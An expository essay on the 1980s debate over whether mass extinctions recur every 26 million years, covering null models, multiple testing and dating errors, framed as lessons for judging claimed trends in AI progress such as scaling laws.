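# What the Dispute over Periodic Mass Extinctions Teaches about Judging Patterns in AI Progress

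## What was the claimed 26-million-year extinction cycle, and why compare AI trends with it?

In a mass extinction, an unusually large share of species dies out within a geologically short time, across many groups of animals and much of the globe. The best known happened about 66 million years ago, at the end of the Cretaceous period, and wiped out the dinosaurs. Until the 1980s most palaeontologists thought of extinction as a continuous process in which species are always at some risk, and a mass extinction is a period when that risk happens to rise. That view gave no reason to expect mass extinctions at regular intervals.

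In February 1984, two palaeontologists at the University of Chicago argued that mass extinctions recur at regular intervals. Raup and Sepkoski (1984), in *Periodicity of extinctions in the geologic past*, examined the marine fossils of the last 250 million years, counted 12 peaks of extinction and found that the peaks fit a cycle of 26 million years (Myr from here on). Fischer and Arthur had already proposed a 32 Myr cycle in 1977, but from less data and without a statistical test. Raup and Sepkoski tried to be more rigorous, and much of the argument since has been about the statistics.

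Periodicity means recurrence at a fixed interval, which is a stronger claim than having an average spacing, since any 12 events have one. These 12, the oldest at 248 Myr ago and the youngest at about 11, are 21.5 Myr apart on average, and would be however unevenly the others fell between those two. A cycle requires the events to fall near evenly spaced dates, though some of those dates may have no event and others several.

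People often make similar claims about AI progress, fitting a regular pattern to a modest number of data points and forecasting from it. Critics have challenged the extinction cycle for forty years, and few claims about AI progress have faced criticism for that long.

### From fossils to a time series

Palaeontologists infer extinctions from fossil finds, which give two dates for each group of animals, one from the oldest layer in which anyone has found it and one from the youngest. Geologists divide the rock record into named intervals of time called stages, which averaged 6.2 million years in the 1984 data. By convention, a group counts as extinct in the stage that contains its last known fossil.

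Sepkoski spent years in the library compiling such ranges. *The Fossil Record of Evolution* (Sepkoski, 1990), a report to NASA on his later and larger database, includes a sample page. Each line has a name and codes for the first and last known intervals. The clam *Concavodonta*, for instance, ranges from the upper Caradocian to the middle Ashgillian, two parts of the Ordovician period, so it counts as one extinction in the Ashgillian. The database covers only sea animals because their fossil record is more complete than that of life on land and more people have studied it.

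*Concavodonta* is a genus, a group of closely related species. The 1984 study used families, which are larger groups of related genera. Raup and Sepkoski preferred families because their record is more uniform than any list of fossil species, but they acknowledged that a family does not register as extinct if 99% of its members die and one species survives. Small extinctions can therefore be missing from the data entirely.

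If 40 families are present in a stage and 6 of them make their last appearance there, the extinction figure for that stage is 15%. Repeating the calculation for every stage gives a series of percentages in time order. Many researchers would also divide by the length of the stage to get a rate per million years. Raup and Sepkoski did not, because nobody knew the lengths well enough. They had two competing geological time scales, Harland's and Odin's, and the stage lengths on the two scales had a correlation of only 0.48 over roughly the last 250 Myr.

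Last appearances can also mislead, because fossils are rare and the youngest known fossil of a group is usually older than the group's true end. If a family died out at the very end of a stage 2 Myr long, but no fossils have been found from its last 3 Myr, the compiler will enter its extinction one stage too early. This is called the Signor–Lipps effect, after the two palaeontologists who described it in 1982, and it makes a sudden extinction look gradual and early. *Forty years later* (Marshall, Reddin and Dunhill, 2023) gives an example from the end of the Permian period, about 250 Myr ago. The last two stages of the Permian both show heavy losses, and for years it was unclear whether the earlier losses were a separate event or belonged to the later one and had been dated too early. Finer time slices eventually produced two distinct peaks, though it remains uncertain how much of the earlier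 peak is due to this misdating.

Raup argued in a March 1986 lecture, published as *Mass extinction*, that random error can blur a regular pattern but cannot create one. A check of 941 trilobite genera in Sepkoski's database, described by Marshall and colleagues, gives his argument some support. Adrain and Westrop found mistakes in 70% of the entries, but correcting them barely changed the curve of trilobite diversity. This is reassuring about counts of genera in one group of animals, but less reassuring about the timing of peaks. Bailer-Jones (2009), in *The evidence for and against astronomical impacts on climate change*, points out that dating errors need not be random, and the Signor–Lipps effect shifts every date in the same direction.

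### Null models, p-values, power and selection

Four statistical ideas recur throughout the dispute. The first is the null model, an explicit account of how the data would arise if the claimed pattern did not exist. Raup used a simple one in the same lecture to ask whether the end-Cretaceous extinction and a large meteorite impact might have coincided by chance. Geologists estimated that about 12 bodies at least 10 km across had struck the Earth in the Phanerozoic, the period of more than half a billion years with abundant animal fossils. For his null model, Raup assumed that the timing of those 12 impacts was unrelated to extinctions.

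The p-value is the probability, under a given null model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Raup calculated that if geologists can date the extinction only to the nearest 6 Myr, one of the 12 impacts will fall inside that window by chance 10% of the time. Narrowing the date to 2 Myr, with the same rocks and null model, lowers that probability to 3%, below the conventional 5% threshold for significance.

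A p-value is not the probability that the null model is true. Bailer-Jones illustrates this with a pack of cards. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a normal pack is 1 in 52, but nobody who draws it concludes that the pack has only a 1 in 52 chance of being normal. A small p-value counts against the particular null model used in the calculation, but another model without the pattern may produce the same data quite easily.

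Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a pattern that is really there. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a sceptic will call it biased only if a fair coin would have less than a 5% chance of landing at least as many heads. In 20 tosses, that requires at least 15 heads, which the biased coin lands about one time in eight. With 200 tosses, the sceptic would detect the bias about six times in seven. A negative result from 20 tosses is therefore poor evidence that the coin is fair.

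A selection effect is a pattern that arises from which cases people record, keep or report. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but plentiful in some meteorites, so geologists treat a layer rich in it as a sign of an impact. By 1986 they had reported such layers at several extinction boundaries. Raup noted that iridium layers might occur throughout the rocks, and that geologists might have found them at extinctions because that was where they had looked. He thought this was less of a concern than it had been, because others had since searched more systematically.

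### The 1984 analysis

Raup and Sepkoski began with about 3,500 marine families. They dropped every family whose range they could not date to a specific stage, every family of doubtful classification and every family still alive today. This left 567 families for the period under study, which ran from 253 to 11.3 Myr ago and contained 39 stages. They defined a peak as any stage with a higher extinction percentage than both its neighbours, and 12 stages qualified. Neighbouring stages cannot both be peaks under this definition, and stages last about 6 Myr, so the method cannot separate events less than about 12 Myr apart.

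They then tried two standard tools. Fourier analysis, which breaks a series down into regular waves and measures the strength of each, showed a strong wave with a period of about 30 Myr. Autocorrelation, which compares the series with a copy of itself shifted in time, gave significant results for shifts of 27 to 35 Myr. They trusted neither tool, because the enforced gap of 12 Myr between peaks can make random data look periodic in a Fourier analysis, and autocorrelation gives too much weight to the long quiet stretches between extinctions.

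So they built a test that used only the dates of the peaks. It slides an evenly spaced series of predicted dates along the real ones until the overall misfit is as small as possible. We can illustrate this with five invented extinctions, at 11, 38, 62, 91 and 113 Myr ago.

A 26 Myr cycle starting arbitrarily at 10 predicts events at 10, 36, 62, 88 and 114. The errors (real date minus nearest prediction) are +1, +2, 0, +3 and −1. Their mean is +1, so we move the whole series by 1, to 11, 37, 63, 89 and 115, and the errors become 0, +1, −1, +2 and −2. We then square the errors, add them up, divide by four (one fewer than the number of events) and take the square root. This gives a standard deviation of about 1.6 Myr, which is our measure of misfit. For a 20 Myr cycle, the best-fitting series is 15, 35, 55, 75, 95 and 115, with errors of −4, +3, +7, −4 and −2 and a misfit of about 4.8 Myr. The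 26 Myr cycle fits these dates far better.

The method does not penalize the second series for having no event at 75. Bailer-Jones counts this as a strength, because a real cycle can still show up when a few of its events went unrecorded, but adds that anyone who claims such a cycle must explain the gaps.

A small misfit doesn't by itself show that a cycle is real. No event can lie further than half a cycle from the nearest predicted date, so short cycles give small errors even on random dates. Raup and Sepkoski therefore shuffled their data to find out what misfit to expect when there is no cycle. A computer put the real extinction percentages in random order, shuffled the order of the long and short stages, picked out the new peaks and fitted the cycle again. It did this 500 times for each whole-number cycle length from 12 to 60 Myr.

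At most cycle lengths, the real extinction peaks fitted about as well as shuffled ones. At 26 million years, they fitted better than all 500 shuffles and another 8,000 that the authors ran as a check, giving a p-value below 0.0001. When the authors kept the stages in their true order and shuffled only the extinction percentages, the p-value rose to 0.0045, which they called the most conservative estimate.

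The paper tested 49 cycle lengths, so at least one was likely to look significant by luck. To allow for this, it ran the whole procedure on more shuffled series and counted how often three or more cycle lengths came out as strong as those around 26 Myr. Below 30 Myr this happened in none of 500 trials, or in 4 of 500 when the stages were kept in their true order. The paper's summary therefore gives a more modest figure, p < 0.01. Chance clusters were much more common above 30 Myr, so this figure depends on counting only the shorter cycles.

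The claim's other weakness was the extinction dates. The table gives Raup and Sepkoski's dates for the 12 peaks, in millions of years before the present.

| Extinction peak | Age (Harland) | Nearest point of the 26 Myr cycle | Error | Age (Odin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Miocene | 11.3 | 13 | −1.7 | 11 |
| Late Eocene | 38 | 39 | −1 | 34 |
| Maastrichtian (end-Cretaceous) | 65 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
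| Cenomanian | 91 | 91 | 0 | 91 |
| Hauterivian | 125 | 117 | +8 | 114 |
| Tithonian | 144 | 143 | +1 | 130 |
| Callovian | 163 | 169 | −6 | 150 |
| Bajocian | 175 | 169 | +6 | 170 |
| Pliensbachian | 194 | 195 | −1 | 189 |
| Norian | 219 | 221 | −2 | 209 |
| Olenekian | 243 | 247 | −4 | 239 |
| Dzhulfian (late Permian) | 248 | 247 | +1 | 245 |

On the Harland scale, eight of the peaks lie within 2 Myr of the cycle, which is striking. But on the Odin scale the Tithonian peak is 14 Myr younger, a shift of more than half a cycle, and the Callovian peak moves by 13 Myr. With the Odin dates, the misfit grows from 3.85 to 5.65 Myr. A 26 Myr cycle was still significant at the 5% level with those dates, but not after correcting for multiple tests, and the authors called that result only corroborative. They thought the Harland scale was better, with some reason, since it was close to the one the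 Geological Society of America had just adopted. They also split the record in two and found significant cycles in each half, at 24 to 28 Myr in the first and 27 to 30 Myr in the second.

### Genera, eight events and a weaker p-value

In 1986 the two returned to the question with genera as well as families. Genera are far more numerous, so a few unusual cases should distort the percentages less, and they are closer to species, which are what actually go extinct. This time a peak counted only if it stood clearly above the background level of extinction around it, and eight did. Raup lists them as the late Permian, late Triassic (the Norian peak in the table), Pliensbachian, Tithonian, Cenomanian, Maastrichtian, late Eocene and middle Miocene. They fill eight of the ten positions in a 26 Myr cycle, with gaps in the Middle Jurassic and the Early Cretaceous. The same peaks appeared in both the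 family and genus data. They were generally sharper among the genera, which also had a small extra peak in the Aptian stage that might fill the Cretaceous gap.

Four of the original 12 peaks had been dropped: the Hauterivian, Callovian, Bajocian and Olenekian. The two authors had already described these in 1984 as low or possibly spurious, so there was a good reason to leave them out. But they also have the four largest errors in the table. Excluding them under a rule about peak height made the timing look much more regular, reducing the misfit on the same 1984 dates from 3.85 to about 1.1 Myr.

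The formal result was stronger than before, with a p-value below 0.0002. According to Bailer-Jones, Raup and Sepkoski themselves later raised the p-value to 0.05 to account for dating errors. His review also gives another route to nearly the same number. Of 500 random series in the 1986 paper, 23 showed a cycle of some length that passed the strict test, so the chance of finding a cycle somewhere in the range was about 0.046, compared with 0.001 for a cycle of 26 Myr in particular. The higher figure is the right one because nobody had a reason to expect 26 Myr in advance. Even the 1977 proposal was for a cycle of 32 Myr.

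Sepkoski kept adding genera to his data. In *Periodicity of extinction*, Sepkoski (1988) reported 11 peaks, set aside two as indistinguishable from background extinction, and found that the other nine matched a 26-million-year cycle with a misfit below 10% of the cycle's length. By his 1990 report, he had concluded that several small peaks in the older family data were only noise from small samples, and he still judged the hypothesis strong despite its many critics.

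Long before then, researchers were basing large claims on the cycle. The 1984 paper favoured a cause beyond the Earth because it seemed incredible that biology or geology could produce so long and regular a cycle. A year later, in *Some implications of mass extinction for the evolution of complex life*, Sepkoski took the cycle, together with the evidence of impacts, as pointing to an ultimate extraterrestrial cause for mass extinctions. Others combined the cycle with a similar claim about the ages of impact craters and proposed regular comet showers. Raup was more guarded than some of his allies, telling his audience in 1986 that periodicity was "alive and well although somewhat nervous".

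### Why set AI trends beside it

The 1984 and 1986 papers were careful work. They stated a null model, corrected for multiple tests, tried a second time scale and reported the dates that fitted badly. The result still changed a lot depending on the choice of peaks, the time scale and the allowance for error. Anyone who claims a pattern should therefore state the rule they used to pick the data points and the null model they rejected, since a p-value means little without them.

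Much of this also applies to AI. A trend in what AI systems can do may rest on a dozen or two leading models, not many more than the number of extinction peaks Raup and Sepkoski had. The measurements are also uncertain, since test scores depend on how the test is marked, and a task's difficulty depends on an estimate of how long a person would need to do it. Still, the patterns can be striking, and people draw large conclusions from them about when machines will do most human work or how much to spend on computing. AI claims are easier to test, however, because each new model adds a data point and a forecast made today can fail within the year, whereas palaeontologists can only re-date and recount the same few extinctions.

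Three kinds of claim about AI progress are worth putting to the same tests. The first is scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a language model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. Developers use them to predict how a larger model will perform before they build it. The second is that some abilities are emergent, meaning that they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, with no gradual rise in between. The third is that AI systems' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people, doubles at a steady rate.

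## What would the extinction record look like if there were no cycle?

In their shuffling test, Raup and Sepkoski assumed that, without a cycle, the extinction percentages could have come in any order. But a record without a cycle need not look shuffled. Between 1984 and 1988, several critics proposed other null models, which differ mainly in how far extinction in one stage depends on extinction in the stages before it.

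### A peak every fourth stage

Hoffman (1985), in *Patterns of family extinction depend on definition and geological timescale*, argued that chance alone would put peaks about 26 Myr apart. Suppose a coin toss decides whether extinction rises or falls from each stage to the next. A peak is a rise followed by a fall, which has a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. Peaks therefore come every four stages on average, and four stages of 6.2 Myr make 24.8 Myr.

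The coin toss is an odd model of extinction, because after a very bad stage the extinction rate is much more likely to fall than to rise further. Shuffled data don't behave like coin tosses either. Their values are independent, so any one of three neighbouring stages is equally likely to be the highest, and the middle one is a peak with probability ⅓. Peaks therefore come every three stages on average, or 18.6 Myr. A year later, Hoffman himself used independent values in *Neutral model of Phanerozoic diversification* (Hoffman, 1986), where the rates at which species appear and die out vary at random from stage to stage. He found no grounds in the record of marine families to reject this model.

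The 12 extinction peaks reported in 1984 are 21.5 Myr apart on average, about halfway between the two models' predictions. Either model gives roughly the right number of peaks without any cycle.

Raup and Sepkoski replied in 1986, as did Gilinsky, that Hoffman had explained the average spacing of the peaks but not the regularity of that spacing, which was what Raup and Sepkoski had claimed. Melott and Bambach, who defend the cycle, consider this an effective answer in *Analysis of periodicity of extinction using the 2012 geological timescale* (2013), and the arithmetic supports them. With coin tosses, the gaps between peaks average four stages, but only 19% are exactly that long. A quarter are two stages long, the shortest possible, and nearly a fifth are six stages or longer.

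The gaps between the 12 peaks of 1984 are not very regular, ranging from 5 to 34 Myr. The eight peaks that Raup and Sepkoski kept in 1986 look far more regular. On the 1984 dates, the gaps between them are 27, 27, 26, 53, 50, 25 and 29 Myr, all close to one or two full cycles. The reply to Hoffman is therefore much more convincing for the shorter list, and depends on whether Raup and Sepkoski were right to drop the other four peaks.

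The shuffling test had already allowed for Hoffman's point, since shuffled records also have chance peaks and the test compares only how evenly the peaks are spaced. Raup and Sepkoski had noticed that the real record had slightly fewer peaks than a typical shuffled one, which they took as a sign of "some memory" in the data. They found that using only shuffled records with the same number of peaks as the real one made almost no difference. The more serious objections began with the fact that matching the number of peaks does not restore this memory to the shuffled records.

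### Memory without a clock

Statisticians call this kind of memory autocorrelation, meaning that each value in a series depends on the values just before it. We should expect it in the fossil record for at least two reasons. First, a mass extinction removes the groups most at risk, and life takes time to recover, so a stage with heavy extinction may make the next few quieter. Stanley suggested in 1990 that this delayed recovery could account for the apparent cycles. Second, the Signor–Lipps effect makes part of each extinction appear in an earlier stage, so neighbouring stages look more alike.

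Kitchell and Pena built memory into their model in 1984, within months of the original claim. They used an autoregressive model, which predicts each value from earlier ones:

x(t) = c + a₁x(t−1) + a₂x(t−2) + … + a₅x(t−5) + e(t)

Here x(t) is the extinction percentage in stage t, e(t) is a random shock, and c and the five a's are constants fitted to the data. Five stages cover about 31 million years.

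A simpler version shows how such a model can produce what looks like a cycle. In this version, each stage's extinction, measured as the distance from its average, is −0.8 times the value two stages earlier, plus a random shock. If one shock pushes extinction 10 points above average and no more follow, the next values are 0, −8, 0, +6.4, 0, −5.1, 0 and +4.1. Extinction is high again after four stages and again after eight, a rhythm of about 25 Myr. Each swing is weaker than the last, but in a real series new shocks keep starting new swings.

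Such a rhythm has no external periodic cause. If comet showers arrived every 26 Myr and one extinction came 5 Myr late, the next would still be due on its original date. In the autoregressive model, a late shock also delays later peaks, so the timing drifts and the regularity disappears over a long enough record. The difference is hard to see in a record of only ten cycles.

Kitchell and Pena found that their model fitted the 1984 data better than either a smooth wave or a series of evenly spaced pulses. They also claimed that the uneven timing and very uneven size of the extinctions ruled out a deterministic explanation. Bailer-Jones thinks this goes too far, since a good fit for one model does not exclude another, but he puts the burden of proof on those who favour the cycle. The fit itself also calls for caution, because a formula with five adjustable coefficients can follow 39 points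 more closely than a simple wave. The comparison is fair only if it penalizes the extra coefficients.

In *On the statistical detection of cycles in extinctions* (1987), Quinn, an ecologist at the University of California, Davis, objected that shuffling destroys autocorrelation, the dependence between neighbouring stages. A real record can therefore differ from its shuffled versions just because it has this dependence, even if it has no cycle. Quinn instead tested the time lags between periods of high extinction and found no evidence of a cycle.

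Raup and Sepkoski deliberately avoided measuring those lags and instead compared each peak separately with the predicted schedule. A single unrecorded extinction turns two lags of 26 Myr into one of 52, and a single false peak splits a lag in two. Quinn's negative result is therefore weaker evidence against a cycle with missing events than against a complete one. It does show that the pattern was too weak to appear in a test that made no allowance for missing or extra peaks.

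### False cycles from the same test

The most damaging criticism came from Wagner and the statistician Stephen Stigler, who had published a short note with Raup and Sepkoski in 1983. In 1987 Stigler and Wagner repeated the analysis with Raup and Sepkoski's method and, as Bailer-Jones reports, agreed that the record was not simply random. They calculated a p-value of 0.006, give or take 0.001, close to Raup and Sepkoski's most conservative estimate of 0.0045.

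They then applied the method to artificial series that had no cycle, including moving averages, in which each value combines several successive random shocks. The method found significant cycles in them as well. It could therefore show that the fossil record differed from a shuffled one, but not whether the difference was due to a cycle or to some other kind of order.

A simplified case shows why a moving average can look periodic. Suppose that true extinction is independent from stage to stage, with values e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, but that the Signor–Lipps effect moves half of each stage's extinctions into the stage before. The recorded values are then

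r₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/2, r₂ = (e₂ + e₃)/2, r₃ = (e₃ + e₄)/2, and so on.

The first change in the record, r₂ − r₁, equals (e₃ − e₁)/2. The next, r₃ − r₂, equals (e₄ − e₂)/2. These two changes share no values, so they are independent, and a rise followed by a fall has a probability of ¼, just as in Hoffman's coin toss. But the third change is (e₅ − e₃)/2, which includes e₃ with the opposite sign, so a high e₃ tends to make the first change a rise and the third a fall. A rise in the record is therefore followed two steps later by a fall two times out of three, and a fall by a rise just as often. A full swing up and down tends to take four stages, or about 25 Myr.

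The table compares this misdated record with the two simpler models. None of them has a cycle.

| Null model | Chance that a stage is a peak | Average gap between peaks | Share of gaps only two stages long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent values (shuffled data) | 1/3 | 3 stages, 18.6 Myr | 40% |
| Coin-toss rises and falls | 1/4 | 4 stages, 24.8 Myr | 25% |
| Independent values, half misdated one stage early | 1/4 | 4 stages, 24.8 Myr | 11% |

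The misdated record has the same average gap between peaks as the coin toss but far fewer short gaps, so its peaks are more evenly spaced. Shuffling removes this evenness. A misdated record can therefore fit a cycle of about 25 million years better than its own shuffled versions, even though the extinctions were independent.

Misdating half of all extinctions is an extreme assumption, but the example bears on Raup's argument that uncertain data can destroy a regular pattern and cannot create one. Raup qualified that argument in the same 1986 lecture, saying there would be a real problem if someone showed that errors in the fossil lists could produce a 26 Myr cycle where none existed. Stigler and Wagner came close to showing that a year later. Errors that tend to fall in one direction can create an apparent cycle, although errors that are random in both directions blur a real one.

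Their other point concerned the lengths of the stages. Raup and Sepkoski placed each extinction at the end of its stage, so a peak could fall on only 39 dates, and the uneven spacing of those dates affects which cycles fit. Bailer-Jones reports that Stigler and Wagner showed that, with stages of these varying lengths, the method tended to produce a cycle of around 26 Myr, a figure that follows from the typical length of a stage.

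Raup and Sepkoski had foreseen part of this in 1984, which is why they also ran the test with the stages in their true order. They also argued that a rhythm in the stages would not invalidate their result. Geologists had drawn many stage boundaries where the fossils change, often at extinctions, so the boundaries may be regular because the extinctions are. Melott and Bambach still make this argument. It has some force, but it also means that the time scale is not independent evidence for when extinctions happened. And the 1984 check covered only the stage lengths. It still shuffled the extinction percentages, so in its null model the extinction percentage in one stage did not depend on those in earlier stages.

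In another exchange in 1988, Raup and Sepkoski argued that the cycle was clear among genera as well as families, though they accepted that settling the matter would take more data. Stigler and Wagner maintained and extended their criticism. More genera reduce the noise in each percentage but do little about errors from the stages themselves or from last known fossils that predate the actual extinctions. Melott and Bambach, who believe in the cycle, call Stigler and Wagner's criticism the most important and durable objection to the original paper and accept that it may hold for the 1984 data.

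### Checking a test on data without a pattern

Stigler and Wagner's approach is useful well beyond extinctions, because anyone can measure how often a test gives false alarms by running it on data known to have no pattern. Smith, an independent geologist, did this for a test that researchers use to find the effects of changes in the Earth's orbit in layered sediments. In *P-hacking, HARKing and confirmation bias in cyclostratigraphic spectral analysis* (Smith), he reports that the test always finds several significant cycles in published studies, and that it found about as many in random simulated data.

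Adding autocorrelation to a null model can make a test less cautious. Independent values produce white noise, which is equally strong at all cycle lengths, while autocorrelated values, in which neighbours are alike, produce red noise, which is strongest at long cycle lengths. A null model with too much red noise predicts very little variation at shorter cycle lengths, so ordinary fluctuations there look significant. In *Periodicity in extinction rates*, Erlykin, Harper and colleagues tested this by feeding 99 random series to software that Melott and Bambach had used in a 2017 paper, with its red-noise setting switched on. They expected about one peak above the 99% significance level, but the software reported 161.

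That is an alarming number of false positives, but it has limited bearing on the fossil record. Erlykin and colleagues drew each random value independently, so their series were white noise. The exercise shows how badly the software performs if the red-noise assumption is wrong. Whether it is wrong for real extinctions depends on how strongly each value in the fossil record is correlated with earlier ones.

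A null model is just as important when the statistic is a simple correlation. In 1984 Rampino and Stothers reported a correlation of 0.996, where 1 is perfect, between the dates of nine extinctions and the dates at which the Sun crossed the central plane of the Galaxy. Stigler called this "seriously misleading", because any two lists of numbers in ascending order are bound to correlate strongly. Bailer-Jones notes that the same nine extinction dates have a correlation of 0.986 with the first nine prime numbers.

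Rampino and Stothers replied with a better comparison, in which only 0.4% of random data sets had a correlation above 0.996. But their extinctions fell up to 14 Myr on one side of the nearest crossing and up to 11 Myr on the other, a spread nearly as wide as the cycle. The correlation was high because both lists ran from recent to ancient, so it was weak evidence that the events coincided.

### The cost of searching many periods

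A test with the right null model can still give a misleading p-value if the researcher tries many cycle lengths and reports the best. Suppose someone tests 49 cycle lengths, as Raup and Sepkoski did, and each has a 1% chance of looking significant by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁹, or about 39%. The true chance is lower because a series that fits a 26 Myr cycle will usually fit a 27 Myr cycle fairly well too. Researchers estimate it by running the whole search on many random series, as Raup and Sepkoski did in 1984.

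This correction greatly changed the result of a 1992 study by Rampino and Caldeira. They combined the dates of 80 events over the last 260 Myr, including mass extinctions, episodes of mountain building and huge volcanic eruptions, and found a cycle of 26 Myr with a reported p-value of 0.0001. Bailer-Jones doubts that figure because they ran only 1,000 random series, and if even one had shown an equally strong cycle, the p-value would have been 0.001. The chance of finding an equally strong cycle at any length between 10 and 65 Myr was 0.045, which is 450 times the p-value they reported.

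Which number is right depends on when the researcher chose the cycle length. Testing only 26 Myr would be fair if earlier, independent data had pointed to that length. No such data existed in 1984, and Quinn objected that Raup and Sepkoski had compared the cycle with their null model only after seeing it in the data. By 1992 the 26 Myr cycle was famous, so Rampino and Caldeira could say that they were testing a known prediction. But their 80 events included mass extinctions, and geologists use some of the other events to define the time scale used to date all 80. Their data were therefore not independent of the claim they were testing, and Bailer-Jones considers 0.045 the more relevant figure.

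### A cycle that came from the length of the record

Raup himself had to withdraw a related claim about reversals of the Earth's magnetic field. The field reverses direction from time to time, and some rocks preserve its direction from when they formed. Extinction researchers were interested in reversals because the field becomes very weak during them, which may let more cosmic rays reach the lower atmosphere. There was also some evidence that large impacts could trigger reversals. If reversals followed the same cycle as extinctions, the two might have a common cause.

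Several researchers thought that reversals of Earth's magnetic field followed a cycle, though they disagreed about its length. In 1983 Negi and Tiwari reported several cycles, including one of 32 to 34 million years and a stronger one of 285 million years, while Mazaud and colleagues found one of 15 million years. Early in 1985 Raup counted the reversals of the last 165 million years in blocks of 5 million years and reported that their rate rose and fell every 30 million years.

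Raup used the same fitting technique as in the extinction study, but he judged the misfit by a standard formula that assumes evenly scattered events instead of comparing it with the misfit of shuffled records. Later in 1985 Lutz showed that this formula makes cycles look more significant than they are and that the length of the record had determined the 30 Myr figure. A record of 165 Myr divides into five parts of 33 Myr or six of 27.5 Myr, so cycles near those lengths can appear simply because of where the record begins and ends.

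A simple check for this problem is to cut the record short and repeat the analysis. A real cycle should stay about the same length, although the evidence for it will weaken. If the cycle's length changes with the length of the record, the cycle comes from the analysis. Raup accepted the criticism and retracted his claim the same year in a note to *Nature*, *Rise and fall of periodicity* (Raup, 1985).

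After the retraction, Stothers (1986) analysed a fuller record in *Periodicity of the Earth's magnetic reversals* and concluded that a cycle of about 30 Myr was statistically significant. Pal and Creer also supported the cycle, and by March 1986 Raup was describing the two new papers as important. *Does the Planetary Dynamo Go Cycling On?* (2016) still judged the question of cycles in the reversals unresolved.

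Lutz's criticism does not apply directly to the extinction cycle, because shuffled records have the same length and end effects as the real one. Stigler and Wagner's criticism does apply, and so does the problem that searching for many patterns makes a chance match more likely. Anyone who claims a regular pattern should compare it with null models that have the same memory and recording errors as the real data, and should account for every pattern they looked for when calculating the p-value.

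## Can a cycle be detected when the dates are uncertain?

The dates of ancient extinctions can be wrong by several million years, and these errors affect any test for a cycle. Random errors make a real cycle harder to detect. Systematic errors can create a false one, as can rounding, which moves many dates onto the same few values.

### Random errors

In 1989 the astronomers Heisler and Tremaine tested how much random error a cycle can survive. They took eight evenly spaced events, to match the eight extinction peaks that Raup and Sepkoski kept in 1986, and moved each one earlier or later by a random amount. As Bailer-Jones reports, they still found the cycle every time when the errors had a standard deviation of 7% of its length, which is 1.8 Myr for a 26 Myr cycle. At 13%, or 3.4 Myr, they could detect it with a confidence of no more than 0.90. At 23%, or 6 Myr, the probability of detecting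 it fell to 0.55. (Bailer-Jones's review converts the 13% to 4.6 Myr, but 13% of 26 is 3.4.)

To see why the cycle fades, imagine a clock whose hand goes round once every 26 Myr. For each extinction, draw an arrow of length 1 from the centre of the clock to where the hand points at that date. If the extinctions are exactly 26 Myr apart, all the arrows point the same way and their average also has length 1. If the dates have nothing to do with the cycle, the arrows mostly cancel out. For a large number of evenly spaced events with random dating errors, the average arrow has length

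R = e^(−2π²s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the errors as a fraction of the cycle. R is 0.91 for errors of 7%, 0.72 for 13% and 0.35 for 23%. Eight random dates with no cycle at all typically give an average arrow about 0.31 long, so at 23% the cycle barely stands out from chance.

Heisler and Tremaine took 6 million years as the average dating error in the extinction record. They concluded that the cycle Raup and Sepkoski had found was either a fluke or the result of some bias in the data. Bailer-Jones calls this conclusion unfounded, arguing that a 55% chance of detecting a real cycle is reasonable.

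He is right that low power does not make a reported cycle false. Suppose a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and a 55% chance of detecting a real cycle. A positive result is then 11 times as likely with a cycle as without one, so someone who had thought the cycle 10% likely should now think it 55% likely. With a power of 95%, the ratio would be 19. Uncertain dates therefore make a positive result weaker evidence, but it still counts in favour of the cycle unless the power falls to the false-alarm rate.

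A better reason for suspicion is that the eight peaks fit the cycle too well. If the cycle were real and the dates were typically wrong by 6 Myr, the peaks should fall 5 or 6 Myr away from its predicted dates. On the 1984 dates, they fall about 1.1 Myr away. With errors as large as 6 Myr, even a real cycle would produce such a close fit less than once in a thousand times. Either the errors were much smaller, or the choice of peaks and time scale made the dates look more regular than they were. Bailer-Jones rejects the first explanation because the uncertainty comes from assigning extinctions to long stages. The second is plausible because the four peaks that Raup and Sepkoski dropped were the four that fitted worst.

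### Records that are only partly periodic

Heisler and Tremaine assumed that every event belonged to the cycle. The record of impact craters is probably more mixed, because asteroids hit the Earth at random times even if comets arrive in regular showers. In 1988 Grieve and colleagues simulated crater records that were half periodic and half random. They detected the right cycle at the 99% confidence level only half the time, even when the age errors were below 10% of the cycle's length, according to *What kind of data would ascertain real periodicity* (Lyytinen 2008).

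In *Detection of real periodicity in the terrestrial impact crater record* (2009), Lyytinen, Jetsu and colleagues extended this with 100,000 artificial records for each combination of sample size, age error and share of random impacts. Each record covered ten cycles and had fewer old craters than young ones, to allow for erosion. They called detection reliable if at least 99% of the records showed the right cycle at the 1% significance level.

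| Share of impacts that are random | Requirements for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| None | 10 craters are enough if the age errors are 5% of the cycle, but 200 are too few if the errors are 30% |
| One third | At least 50 craters, with errors of 10% or less |
| Two thirds | 200 craters are too few, even with errors of 5% |

A real cause that accounts for a third of impacts could therefore go undetected in a crater record far better than the present one.

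Archaeologists have a similar problem with radiocarbon dates. *Radiocarbon dating uncertainty constrains our ability to identify cyclical human-environment dynamics* reports simulations in which researchers put known cycles into artificial records and identified them correctly at best 42% of the time. The paper also notes that the irregular errors of radiocarbon dates can produce false cycles.

### Rounded ages and the crater cycle

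The best-known example of a cycle that may be partly due to systematic error is in the ages of impact craters. Late in 1983 Davis, Hut and the physicist Richard Muller proposed that an unseen companion star of the Sun disturbs distant comets every 26 Myr and sends some of them towards the Earth. If they were right, impact craters should follow the same cycle as extinctions. Alvarez and Muller (1984), in *Evidence in Crater Ages for Periodic Impacts on the Earth*, looked for this cycle in a list of 88 dated craters. They kept the 11 that were at least 10 km across and between 5 and 250 Myr old, with a stated age error of 20 Myr or less.

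Alvarez and Muller replaced each crater with a bell curve as wide as its age error, added the curves together and used Fourier analysis to look for regular waves. The strongest wave had a period of 28.4 Myr and last peaked 13 Myr ago, the same date as in the extinction cycle. They then generated 1,000 sets of random ages, and only 8 of these had an equally strong wave at that period or a shorter one. The two cycles drift apart because the extinction cycle has a shorter period, 26 Myr. By the great extinction at the end of the Permian, the craters are a full cycle behind. Alvarez and Muller attributed this to poor data between 150 and 200 Myr ago.

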